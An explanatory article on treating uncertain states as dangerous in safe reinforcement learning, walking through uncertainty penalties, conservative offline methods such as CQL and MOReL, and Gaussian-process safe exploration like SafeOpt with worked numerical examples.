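# Treating unknown states as dangerous in safe reinforcement learning, and what it costs

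## What it means to treat the unknown as dangerous

In safe reinforcement learning, a pessimistic default is a design rule that treats untried or uncertain states and actions as dangerous until evidence shows they are safe. Engineers use such rules where a single mistake during trial and error could wreck a machine or hurt someone. However, much of what a system has never tried is harmless and some of it is useful, so a system that avoids all of it also misses safe and useful options.

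Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns from the consequences of its actions. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) describes the basic loop. The agent observes a state (such as a robot's sensor readings or a patient's vital signs), chooses an action, receives a number called the reward, and arrives in a new state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and it learns by changing that policy to collect more total reward over time.

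An action can bring a high reward now and lead to disaster ten steps later, so the next reward alone is a poor guide to choosing actions. An action's value is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy, usually with later rewards counting for less. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) points out that an agent with accurate values can easily recover a near-optimal policy. In practice, the agent has to estimate values from past experience, and its estimates are unreliable where that experience is sparse.

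Reward measures how well the task is going. Many designs for dangerous settings add a second number, the safety cost, which measures harm. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) ask the agent to collect as much reward as it can while keeping its expected total cost within a safety budget. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) set a stricter condition for their main example, a rover on Mars. Each cell of the rover's map has a safety level that nobody knows in advance, and at every step the rover must stand in a cell whose level is above a threshold. This rules out the occasional bad accident that a budget on expected cost would allow if the average stayed low, although the rover can only meet the condition with high probability. The designers must also give the rover a few starting cells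 that they already know are safe.

### Deciding on a shifted estimate

Suppose the rover has a handful of noisy readings from the ground near some cell. From these it can compute an estimate of the danger in the cell and also a measure of how far off the estimate may be. The pessimistic default puts the two together:

judged danger = estimated danger + k × uncertainty

The agent stays out whenever the judged danger exceeds the limit. The designer chooses k, a positive number, and a larger k makes the agent more cautious. At k = 0 the agent would act on its best guess alone. For quantities where more is better, such as reward or the rover's safety level, the agent subtracts the uncertainty instead of adding it. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) has perhaps the simplest version, which takes the average reward an action has earned so far and subtracts a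 penalty that shrinks as the number of tries grows.

With no data, the shift can become unlimited. The method of Murali and colleagues averages the readings within a set distance of a cell. If there are none, the error band around the estimate is infinite, and the rover can clear the cell only by reasoning outward from a neighbouring cell it already knows to be safe. Once readings come in, the band has two parts. The part due to measurement noise shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of readings, so four times as many readings roughly halve it. The other part allows for the ground being different where the rover took its readings, and for a fixed averaging distance, more readings don't shrink it.

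Wendl and colleagues apply the same idea to a running total of cost. Before each action, their agent adds the cost so far to the predicted cost of taking the action and then switching to a cautious policy. The prediction includes a penalty at every step, proportional to the uncertainty of the agent's model of the world. If the total reaches the safety budget, the agent follows the cautious policy instead of its own plan. Every pessimistic design needs a fallback like this, something to do when it rules an option out, even if that is only standing still.

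Reinforcement learning more commonly follows the opposite principle, "optimism in the face of uncertainty". The agent scores each option by the best value that the evidence still allows, which draws it towards the options it has tried least. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes both rules as one formula, an average plus a multiple of the spread. A positive multiplier gives optimism about reward, and a negative one gives pessimism.

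*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) explains the difference with slot machines. In a version with invented numbers, two machines pay between 0 and 1 per play. The records show an average of 0.60 over 400 plays of machine A and 0.75 over 4 plays of machine B. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average can be from the true one, gives a 95 per cent error band of about 0.07 either way for A and 0.68 for B. A's true average therefore probably lies between 0.53 and 0.67, and B's between 0.07 and the maximum of 1. A player who goes by the best guess picks B, as does an optimist, but a pessimist picks A because its lower end is higher.

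Optimism works well when the player can keep playing. If B is a bad machine, a few more plays will lower its average and the player will move on. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) presents a version of this rule whose losses grow as slowly as any method can achieve in the worst case, up to a logarithmic factor, and *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that the effects of optimism fade as the agent resolves its uncertainty. An optimistic mistake generates the experience that corrects it, but this does not help if the mistake destroys the rover. It also does not help an agent that has to learn from old records alone. Steier observes that such an agent cannot gather new experience, and that optimism only leads it to choose poorly supported actions with confidence.

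Jiang and Xie prove a guarantee for the pessimist in a few lines. The proof assumes that every error band contains the machine's true average. The chosen machine then pays at least its own lower bound, which is at least as high as the best machine's lower bound because the player chose the highest. The player's loss therefore cannot exceed the gap between the best machine's true average and its lower bound. This guarantee is strong when the records cover the best machine well, but nearly useless when hardly anyone has played it. If B really pays 0.90 and A pays 0.60, a pessimist who chooses A loses 0.30 on every play and never finds out. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) makes the corresponding point about rules in general, that pessimism does better when the records often include good options, but optimism may do better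 when they seldom do.

A designer can use both principles in one system. The agent of Wendl and colleagues explores optimistically in a simulation built from its own model, where accidents do no harm, and acts pessimistically in the real world. The rover of Murali and colleagues keeps a list of cells that could still turn out to be safe. It uses the list to decide where on cleared ground to take its next readings, but it does not drive into a cell just because the cell could be safe.

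### Missed and phantom catastrophes

Any rule that classifies states or actions as safe or dangerous can make two kinds of error. A *missed catastrophe* (a false negative) is a dangerous state or action classified as safe, and a *phantom catastrophe* (a false positive) is a safe one classified as dangerous.

| | System judges it safe | System judges it dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Truly dangerous** | Missed catastrophe | Correct block |
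| **Truly safe** | Correct use | Phantom catastrophe |

Suppose the rover faces 100 cells it has never visited, and 2 of them would tip it over. Trusting every cell results in 2 misses and no false alarms, while blocking every cell results in no misses and 98 false alarms. Accuracy is a poor way to judge such a rule, because trusting every cell is correct for 98 of the 100 cells but misses both dangerous ones.

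To follow a rule between these extremes, the rover needs some evidence about which cells are dangerous. Suppose it photographs the field from a distance and computes a danger score for each cell, and its designer bars it from cells that score above a threshold. One of the two bad cells looks steep in the photograph and the other looks fairly ordinary. A high threshold might block 15 cells, including the steep-looking bad cell but not the other. A threshold low enough to catch both might have to block 40. Suppose also that the rover can scan the same field with a laser, which distinguishes slopes from shadows much better. The errors with these invented figures are as follows.

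| Evidence and rule | Missed catastrophes | Phantom catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| None, trust every cell | 2 | 0 |
| Photograph, lax line (blocks 15) | 1 | 14 |
| Photograph, strict line (blocks 40) | 0 | 38 |
| None, block every cell | 0 | 98 |
| Laser scan, lax line (blocks 3) | 1 | 2 |
| Laser scan, strict line (blocks 8) | 0 | 6 |

With the photograph alone, moving the line reduces one error but increases the other. Catching the second bad cell adds 24 false alarms. Raising k has a similar effect, though it most affects the cells with the least evidence. Going from the photograph with a lax line to the laser scan with a strict one reduces both errors, from 1 miss and 14 false alarms to 0 and 6, which no line on the photograph could have done. Which setting is best for given evidence depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

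Murali and colleagues report a similar result. On artificial grids and real terrain data from Mars, their method found nearly three times as many safe states as an older method for the same problem, without any safety violations. Much of the ground the older method had kept off limits was therefore safe, and the new method opened it by making better use of readings. But their guarantee assumes that the designer knows in advance how sharply safety can change from one place to the next.

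*Coverage* is the set of possible states and actions for which a system has enough evidence to act, and the laser scan extends it. *Overcaution* is the reward, time or usefulness that the system loses to phantom catastrophes because it has ruled out safe options. Some of the 98 blocked cells may hold nothing of interest, so blocking them loses little, but blocking a single cell may lose the mission a great deal of value if that cell holds the best rock sample on the site. A rover that never enters a blocked cell also misses the most direct evidence that the block was a mistake.

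### Ignorance, chance and punishment

The uncertainty in the formula has to be epistemic, which means that it comes from ignorance and more information can reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) distinguishes this from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world and remains no matter how much an agent learns. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) illustrates the difference with a coin of unknown bias. After many flips the estimate of the bias is tight, but the next flip is as random as ever. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) classes fixed obstacles, such as a boulder that never moves, as epistemic dangers, since an agent that knows the map can drive round them. A slope of loose gravel that gives way once in fifty crossings is an aleatoric danger, because it remains dangerous however well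 the rover knows it. *SHAPO* (2026), a paper on training agents to explore safely, describes safe exploration as a matter of epistemic uncertainty in regions where data is scarce, which is also the kind of uncertainty a pessimistic default acts on.

Treating the unknown as dangerous is different from risk aversion, which people often mean by "caution". Suppose the rover has taken two routes many times. The first always takes 10 hours. The second takes 5 hours nine times out of ten and 30 hours the tenth time, for an average of 7.5 hours. A risk-averse planner may still choose the first route, and another thousand trips would not change its choice, because the odds are already known and it is avoiding the one-in-ten chance of a 30-hour trip. A planner that is pessimistic only about the unknown would have avoided the second route when it was new, but would take it now because it is faster on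 average.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, separate the two mathematically. Their idealised agent holds many candidate models of the world, each with a probability. It keeps enough of the most probable models to cover a set share of its belief, such as 95 per cent, and then picks the policy with the highest expected reward under the worst model it has kept. The agent averages over chance within each model and is pessimistic only in choosing among models. Because this pessimism discourages exploration, the agent can also defer to a mentor, who may be a human, and it is more likely to do so the more the mentor might earn beyond the agent's own worst-case value. Cohen and Hutter contrast this with Heger's 1994 design, which prepares for the worst possible outcome even when the odds are known. They report that a later experiment by Gaskett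 found that such extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

The two attitudes are less distinct in practice than in these examples. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) applies measures of risk aversion to epistemic uncertainty as well as to chance, so a designer can be risk-averse about ignorance too. But the choices remain separate, as *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* shows by combining aversion to costly outcomes with optimistic exploration.

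Even a harsh penalty for harm can't replace treating unknown states as dangerous, because it only affects choices where the agent has met the harm or can predict it. Suppose a designer subtracts 1,000 points from the rover's reward whenever it tips over. For a cell with no record, the value estimate is whatever the learning program started with or carried over from other places. If that estimate is favourable, the rover drives in and learns about the penalty by tipping over.

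Wendl and colleagues keep the safety cost separate from the reward, which stops the agent from making up for harm with high performance elsewhere. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (2022) also defines safety as a cost that must stay below a fixed threshold. But a separate cost is not pessimistic by itself. An agent that compares only its best guess of the cost with the threshold will still enter an unknown cell if the guess is low. It treats the unknown as dangerous only once it adds its uncertainty to that guess.

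### Three families of design

Designers have built this default into learning systems in three main ways. Conservative offline reinforcement learning trains a policy only on recorded experience and gives low value estimates to actions the records hardly cover. Gaussian-process methods use a statistical model that attaches an error band to every prediction. They start from a few states known to be safe and extend this set as measurements come in. Shields check each action an agent proposes and block or replace those they cannot confirm are safe, often using a safety critic, a learned estimate of how likely or how severe a later violation would be.

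## Conservative offline reinforcement learning: low values for untried actions

An offline agent has to compare actions, including ones that rarely or never appear in its data. If it relies on unadjusted value estimates, it tends to choose actions whose value it has overestimated. Conservative methods are meant to prevent this.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose an agent must choose among ten actions that are all worth 0. Its estimates of their values contain random errors, which follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate, which is the one with the highest error, and that estimate averages about 1.5. The choice does no harm here because all ten actions are equally good, but the agent expects to earn about 1.5 and will earn 0.

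In practice some estimates are much noisier than others, and picking the highest estimate favours the actions with the fewest records. Suppose nine of the actions have many records and errors of about 0.1, while the tenth has few records and errors of about 1. The tenth then has the highest estimate about 44 per cent of the time, and when it does, its estimate is too high by about 0.9 on average.

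The error also spreads to other estimates. Most agents of this kind learn values by bootstrapping, which means that they compute one estimate from another:

target for an action = reward + γ × highest estimate in the next state

Here γ is the discount, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An action that earns no immediate reward but leads to the ten-way choice above also gets a target of about 1.5, as does the action before it.

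Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) explain in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that an offline agent moves its policy towards actions it overrates and collects no new data to correct the error. A common safeguard is to train several networks and use the lowest of their estimates. When Kumar and colleagues tested this on records of a simulated one-legged robot, the hopper, the predicted value was too high by about 3.7 million with two networks and by about 24,000 with twenty. They also found inflated values for unrecorded actions even with data sets of a million steps, so a large but narrow data set does not prevent overestimation.

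Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often policies drift away from the recorded actions. They first trained a policy only to imitate the records and marked out a region meant to hold about 95 per cent of its actions. The imitator left this region 6.8 per cent of the time. Two methods that started from the same point but also followed value estimates, with no explicit pessimism, left it 16.8 and 31.3 per cent of the time. Actions outside the region also tended to have higher value estimates, as one would expect if overestimation was drawing the policies out.

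### Subtracting a penalty, or halting

The simplest remedy is to subtract an uncertainty penalty, as in the shifted estimate from the previous section. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) uses one such method, PEVI, whose penalty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records. PEVI subtracts the penalty at every step of the bootstrapping calculation, so the penalties add up along a path. A well-recorded action can still get a low value if it leads to states the records hardly cover.

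Counting works only when states repeat exactly, and camera images and joint angles almost never do. Methods for such data must estimate their own uncertainty, and their penalties are only as accurate as those estimates. Kumar and colleagues wrote in 2020 that offline learning requires very accurate uncertainty estimates and that methods relying on them had generally not performed well.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) makes the penalty all or nothing. It learns a model of the environment from the records, then trains the policy inside that model. The experiments use four versions of the model, trained from different random starting points. Their predictions of the next state should nearly match where records are plentiful and differ where records are scarce. If any two predictions for a state and action differ by more than a threshold, MOReL labels that state and action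 unknown. An agent that takes an unknown action in the model goes to an extra state called HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives a penalty at every step. With a penalty of 1 per step and a discount of 0.99, HALT has a value of −100, so the policy learns to avoid anything that leads there.

HALT exists only during training, and the design has no separate fallback for when the agent is running. If bad luck takes the finished policy into an unknown state in the real world, it still takes whatever action its network produces.

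Kidambi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can raise false alarms, labeling a state "unknown" because the agent cannot guarantee that its model is accurate there, even when it is. In return, a policy's score in the pessimistic model is approximately a lower bound on its score in the real environment. Policies trained in a model without HALT did well at first, but on three of the four simulated robots their performance could fall sharply after a few hundred rounds of improvement, probably because they had learned to exploit the model's mistakes. With HALT, learning was stable. MOReL had the best average score in 12 of 20 combinations of robot and data set, compared with 5 for the next best method.

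*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the idea but drops the large penalty. Its imagined episodes end when they enter an unknown region, and the agent earns zero from then on. Zero is pessimistic only if continuing would have earned more than zero. If every step in a task has a negative reward, ending early could be the best outcome, so a designer using this version has to check the scale of the rewards.

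### Conservative Q-Learning

MOReL needs a model of the environment and a way of measuring disagreement. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), the method of Kumar and colleagues, needs neither. It changes how the agent fits its value estimates, which researchers write as Q. An ordinary agent chooses the estimates that minimise the squared gap between each estimate and its target. CQL minimises this instead:

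α × (average Q over the penalised actions − average Q over the recorded actions) + ½ × average of (Q − target)²

The penalised actions are usually the ones the current policy favours. The first average lowers their values, and the second raises the values of recorded actions. If an action is equally frequent under the policy and in the records, the two effects cancel out. An action that the policy chooses often but that rarely appears in the records loses value. The designer sets the penalty weight α, and a larger α makes the agent more conservative.

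A case with a single decision shows what this does. Action A makes up 90 per cent of the records and is worth 5. Action B makes up 10 per cent and is worth 8. The agent has enough records to know both values exactly, and the designer spreads the penalty evenly, half on each action. Setting the slope of the formula to zero gives the estimate for each action:

estimate = true value − α × (share of the penalty ÷ share of the records − 1)

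For A the bracket is 0.5 ÷ 0.9 − 1, or about −0.44, so its estimate goes up. For B it is 0.5 ÷ 0.1 − 1, or 4, so its estimate goes down by four times α.

| | Action A | Action B | The agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 5 | 8 | |
| Estimate at α = 0.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 | B |
| Estimate at α = 1 | 5.4 | 4.0 | A |

The choice changes at a weight of about 0.68, and above that the agent gives up 3 points every time it acts. An even penalty is a simplification, because in the version that Kumar and colleagues mostly test, the penalty is larger for actions with higher estimates. With this version and a weight of 1, the agent still prefers A, but only by 5.3 to 5.0.

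B loses value here even though the agent knows exactly what B is worth. The penalty depends on B's share of the records, not on their number, so B would lose just as much with a million records as with a thousand. CQL is therefore a rough way of treating the unknown as bad, because it also penalises actions that are merely unusual. Kumar and colleagues note that the weight needed for their guarantees shrinks as data accumulates, so a designer with plenty of data can lower it, but B will stay undervalued if the weight is left fixed.

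The right weight also depends on the scale of the rewards. If A were worth 50 and B 80, the choice would flip at a weight of about 6.8. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that designers often fix the weight between 1 and 10. Others let the program adjust it during training, based on the gap between the values of unrecorded and recorded actions.

Kumar and colleagues prove two lower bounds. The first is for a simpler version of CQL that only pushes values down and leaves out the average over recorded actions. If α is large enough to outweigh the sampling error, this version underestimates the value of every action in every recorded state. At a weight of 1, it would put A at 4.4 and B at 3.0. The second bound is for the full version and applies only to the policy's expected value, the average over the actions it might take, so estimates for single actions can still be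 too high. In the example, A's estimate of 5.4 is above its true value of 5, but a policy that picks A and B equally often has an estimated value of 4.7, below its true value of 6.5.

The full version has a tighter bound on the average value than the simpler version, but it no longer bounds the value of each action. On one set of hopper records, the simpler version underestimated the policy's value by about 151 and the full version by about 43. On another set, the figures were about 157 and 7.

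Both proofs assume that the records for each state include every available action, so they don't cover actions that nobody took. If the agent stored its estimates in a table, the penalty would lower the value of such an action without limit, because there would be no data to counteract the penalty. In a neural network, the estimate also depends on how the network generalises from similar actions. CQL also penalises actions only in recorded states, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the trained policy may still reach states outside the data.

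In 2020, CQL did much better than other methods on simulated benchmarks. On a dataset that mixed random and expert behaviour from a two-legged walker, it scored 91, where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert. No other method tested scored above 3. In the largest mazes, CQL reached the goal only about 15 per cent of the time, but the other methods never reached it.

### Loosening the penalty

Later work has mostly tried to penalise less. *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) trains the value of an unrecorded action towards a figure slightly below the value of the best recorded action in the same state, just low enough that the agent prefers the recorded action. In the idealised form of this rule, B in the example would keep its value of 8, because the records contain it. *Strategically Conservative Q-Learning* (Shimizu, Hong and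 colleagues, 2024) concentrates the penalty on actions far from the data, because neural networks are fairly good at filling in between data points but poor at predicting far beyond them. Both methods reduce the number of false catastrophes by defining the unknown more carefully, and both depend on a learned judgement of where the data ends.

More recent results cast doubt on whether adjusting α is enough. Lin and colleagues trained CQL with different values of α on Cube Double, a simulated object-manipulation task. The policy strayed from the recorded behaviour least often when α was 2, but it succeeded most often when α was 10. Values above 10 made it succeed less often without keeping it any closer to the recorded behaviour. Lin and colleagues suggest that a very strong penalty lowers the estimated values of all actions together, until they no longer separate good actions from bad ones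 or recorded actions from unrecorded ones. The result comes from one task, and the explanation is a conjecture. If it is right, increasing α beyond some point reduces success without making the policy safer.

Their own proposal removes the penalty from the value estimates. One network learns only to imitate the records and suggests several actions, and a separately trained value estimate picks the best of them. Over 30 simulated tasks, this raised the success rate of IQL, another widely used offline method, from about 48 to 68 per cent. The method worked well even with ordinary value learning that had no conservative term. These results come from a preprint by a robotics company testing its own method. The method makes better use of what the data covers but doesn't extend that coverage. It keeps the pessimistic default but moves it to the imitating network, so an action that this network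 never suggests can't be chosen, however good it is.

*Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes bootstrapped targets using next actions whose values are less uncertain, so that fewer errors enter the calculation. Other methods, such as the Bayesian NEUBAY, drop the penalty altogether.

### What the records can support

The guarantee that Jiang and Xie prove for slot machines also holds for whole policies. With enough data, a pessimistic agent does nearly as well as the best policy that the records cover well, but it may miss a better policy that the records don't cover.

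Steier describes the usual measure of coverage, the concentrability coefficient, which compares how often the target policy would be in each situation with how often the records contain that situation. If the best policy spends 20 per cent of its time in a situation that makes up 1 per cent of the records, the coefficient is at least 20. A higher coefficient means the agent needs more data for the same accuracy. If the best policy does something the records never contain, the coefficient is infinite, and no amount of data ensures consistent improvement without further assumptions. Steier recommends estimating coverage before using a learned policy and, if coverage is poor, holding the policy back until more data has been collected.

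Kidambi and colleagues put a figure on the loss. Apart from errors that shrink with more data and better planning, MOReL's shortfall against the best policy is at most

2R ÷ (1 − γ) × average of γ^T

where R is the largest reward per step and T is the number of steps before the best policy first does something unknown. With R at 1 and γ at 0.99, total values lie between −100 and 100. If the best policy meets the unknown at step 100, the bound is about 73. If it does so at step 500, the bound is about 1.3. One gap in the records near the start of the best route can therefore waste most of what the agent might have earned, whereas a gap near the end hardly matters.

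The MOReL paper also shows that, in the worst case, any method that learns only from the records must lose nearly as much, because the records look the same whether the unrecorded option is excellent or disastrous. Some of the overcaution in offline learning therefore comes from the missing data and would remain under any design. Missing data also mattered a great deal in the paper's experiments. On a four-legged robot called Ant, MOReL scored 3,663 when it learned from records of a partly trained policy and 1,001 when it learned from the same amount of random behaviour.

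### Safe behaviour from the wrong reward

A pessimistic agent tends to stay close to its training data, which can keep it safe even without a definition of safety. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing the true reward in standard data sets with zero everywhere, with random numbers, or with the negative of the true reward. They trained about 16,000 agents in all. The table shows some of their scores on a scale from 0 (random) to 100 (expert). ATAC is a strongly pessimistic method.

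| Records and method | Recorded behaviour | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium quality, ATAC | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, many mixed policies, ATAC | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Half-cheetah, medium and expert, ATAC | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| Walker, medium quality, CQL | 62.0 | 81.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |

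Agents trained on the medium-quality hopper records did better with false rewards than with the true one. In those records, the hopper fell after 457 steps on average. ATAC agents trained with any of the three false rewards stayed up for more than 997 of a possible 1,000 steps, even when the reward was the exact opposite of what the designers wanted.

Li and colleagues attribute this to how the data is recorded. A hopper recording stops when the robot falls, so the long recordings are also the good ones. To stay within the recorded data for as long as possible, an agent has to keep hopping. They call the tendency to stay within the data a "survival instinct" and prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent has it. If the data contains only safe states and some safe policy stays among them, such an agent will, with high probability, visit only safe states.

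The other rows show when the effect disappears. Runs of the half-cheetah, another simulated robot, cannot end early, so all its recordings have the same length, and whether a policy stays within them is unrelated to its quality. When the data come from many different policies, an agent can stay within the data in many ways, some of them bad. CQL, a popular method, failed on the walker with false rewards, so its pessimism may be too weak to produce the effect.

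Two details of the experiment limit the conclusions it supports. For each data set and each false reward, Li and colleagues chose the degree of pessimism that gave the best true score, which a designer without the true reward couldn't have done. They also deleted the final step of every fall from the hopper and walker records before training on false rewards. If they had left the falls in, falling would have been familiar, and an agent could have stayed within its records by falling over.

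### Low value and danger

The deleted falls show that a low value estimate is different from a judgement of danger. A pessimistic estimate is low when an action earns little reward or when the records hardly cover it. Neither means that the action is harmful, and a harmful action may appear often in the records and earn a high reward.

Suppose a rover's reward depends only on the rock samples it collects. The best samples are along a crumbling ledge, so operators have driven this rover and others like it there hundreds of times, and one drive in fifty has ended in a fall. The data cover the ledge well, so pessimism subtracts almost nothing from its estimated value. A fall loses the samples the rover would have collected later, but the reward includes no penalty for losing the rover itself. If the ledge still earns more on average, the agent will drive along it. A larger α would make this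 missed catastrophe more likely, because the ledge is common in the data. Pessimism about value guards against a catastrophe only if the reward or a separate safety cost includes the harm, or if the harm lies outside the data.

Offline methods for safe learning therefore estimate the safety cost separately, and some bias the estimate upwards. Li and colleagues cite one such method, constraints penalized Q-learning by Xu, Zhan and Zhu, which makes pessimistic estimates of both the value and the violation of safety limits. Reversing the signs of the CQL penalty can produce such a cost estimate, making rare actions look more harmful than the records suggest.

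The choice between the two versions of CQL matters more for costs than for rewards. Suppose the common action A and the rare action B keep their earlier shares of 90 and 10 per cent, with an even penalty weighted at 0.1 and a cost limit of 0.50. A's true cost is 0.52, just over the limit, and B's is 0.20.

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| True cost | 0.52 (too high) | 0.20 (acceptable) |
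| Full version, reversed | 0.48 (allowed) | 0.60 (blocked) |
| Simpler version, reversed | 0.58 (blocked) | 0.70 (blocked) |

The full version raises the average cost estimate, as intended, but lowers the estimate for the common action, so it allows the dangerous action and blocks the safe one. The simpler version overestimates every cost, so it blocks the dangerous action but also everything else except the agent's fallback. An average is enough for comparing policies by reward, but a safety limit on each action needs a bound that holds for each action, and that bound produces more false alarms.

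Li and colleagues tried an alternative that needs no cost estimate. They deleted every recorded step with a safety cost, so that harmful situations would be unfamiliar, and trained ordinary pessimistic agents on the rest. They used 16 data sets in which a simulated point robot or car has to press buttons, push objects, reach goals or drive in circles. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on 9 of the 16. The best specialised safe-learning method for each data set, which was given the full records and the limit, stayed within it on 7. Li and colleagues call these results preliminary, and the failures were sometimes large. When the car had to drive in circles, ATAC's agents incurred five to six times the permitted cost, although they had learned only from harmless steps.

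## Gaussian-process safe sets that grow from known safe states

An offline agent has only recorded data, but a rover or a program that tunes a machine can take new measurements that may show that a state it has been avoiding is safe. Gaussian-process methods use these measurements to enlarge the safe set, the states the agent has so far judged safe.

### A prediction with an error band

A Gaussian process is a statistical method for estimating a curve or surface from readings at a few points. For every point it gives a best guess and a standard deviation, which measures how far off the guess may be. It assumes nearby points have similar values, and the designer specifies how similar with a formula called the kernel. The kernel usually includes a lengthscale, which is roughly the distance over which a reading remains informative.

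Suppose a rover takes one exact reading and finds a safety level of 4, where anything below 0 is dangerous. Before the reading, the best guess was 0 everywhere, with a standard deviation of 2. The predictions below use a common kernel with a lengthscale of 10 metres, and the lower bound is the best guess minus two standard deviations.

| Distance from the reading | Best guess | Standard deviation | Lower bound |
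|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 4.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 m | 3.53 | 0.94 | 1.65 |
| 10 m | 2.43 | 1.59 | −0.75 |
| 20 m | 0.54 | 1.98 | −3.42 |
| 40 m | 0.00 | 2.00 | −4.00 |

The error band widens with distance from the reading until the prediction is back to what it was before the reading. The band's lower bound is the shifted estimate from the first section, with k set to 2. If the rover enters only places where this bound is at least 0, it can go about 8.3 metres. At 10 metres the best guess is still well above 0, and the rover stays out only because of the uncertainty.

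The result depends heavily on the lengthscale. If the designer had chosen 20 metres, the same reading would have cleared about 16.7 metres.

### How SafeOpt certifies a new point

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm for finding the best of many options, such as therapies or settings for a robot's controller, without trying a dangerous one. An option is safe if its true score is at or above a threshold, but each trial gives only a noisy score. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses a version of the algorithm to tune a communications network, where a bad setting could leave some users with a poor signal.

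The designers have to supply a safe seed, which is at least one option they already know to be safe. Without it the agent would have nowhere to begin. Newer variants have kept this requirement, among them *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026), which calculates its error bands differently. The designers also supply a Lipschitz constant, a cap on how fast safety can change with distance. The agent then certifies a new point if some point already in the safe set satisfies this rule:

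lower bound at the safe point − cap × distance to the new point ≥ threshold

Suppose the threshold is 0 and the lower bound at a known point is 3. If safety can change by at most 1 per metre, it can't fall below 0 within 3 metres, so the agent certifies everything up to that distance. With a cap of 3 per metre, it certifies only 1 metre, even though the reading and the ground are the same.

The agent can then take readings at the new points and apply the rule again. Suppose safety really falls by 0.5 per metre, so the ground is safe for 6 metres, and the rover takes exact readings but can stop only at whole metres. With a cap of 1, it first clears 3 metres. It reads 1.5 there, which is enough to clear the fourth metre, and then 1.0 at 4 metres, which is enough to clear the fifth. At 5 metres it reads 0.5, which is too little to clear another metre, so it stops. With a cap of 3, it clears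 the first metre, reads 2.5 there, and stops because it would need 3 to go further. A cap that is too high can therefore slow exploration and, when the possible states are some distance apart, permanently exclude safe ones.

The cap is also hard to choose. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause later extended SafeOpt to moving robots in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016). An anonymous NIPS reviewer of the paper objected that designers rarely know the cap in advance, and that in many applications no finite cap exists, since safety changes abruptly when a robot hits an obstacle.

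Sui and colleagues offer a way around this. The agent can also certify a point if the Gaussian process's lower bound there is above the threshold, as in the table above. In practice, it can use this test alone, without the cap on how fast the function changes. The set then often grows faster, but the agent relies more on the kernel. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) instead derives the cap from a bound on the function's overall roughness. The theory behind the error bands already needs such a bound, so the designer has one fewer assumption to get right.

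### Choosing where to measure

Many readings inside the safe set would give the agent no information about the states outside it. SafeOpt therefore looks for expanders, which are safe states where a favourable reading could certify another state as safe. It finds them by applying the certification rule with the upper end of the error band instead of the lower end.

Suppose cells P and Q are both in the safe set, each 2 metres from the nearest uncertified cell. The safety value can change by at most 1 per metre, and the safety threshold is 0. The error band at P runs from 0.5 to 4, so the best case at the uncertified cell is 4 − 2 = 2. This is above the threshold, so a reading at P might certify that cell, which makes P an expander. The band at Q runs from 0.5 to 1.5, so Q is not an expander because even the best case is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, which is below the threshold.

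SafeOpt also keeps a list of safe points that might be the best. Each round, it measures whichever point on either list has the widest error band. Sui and colleagues compared this with a simpler rule that always measures the safe point with the highest upper bound. On randomly generated functions, the simpler rule sometimes got stuck at a mediocre point because it skipped low-scoring points at the edge of the safe set that would have let the set grow.

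SafeOpt was also tested on two sets of recorded data. In the first, a set of film ratings, it had to recommend films without choosing any that the user had rated below the overall average. For one user it started from *Return of the Jedi*, and its next four choices all met that threshold, while an ordinary optimistic method picked a film below it on its fourth try. The second set came from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal injuries, where bad electrode settings are often painful. In both tests, SafeOpt explored a large part of the options it could safely reach and very rarely chose an unsafe one.

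### Getting there and back

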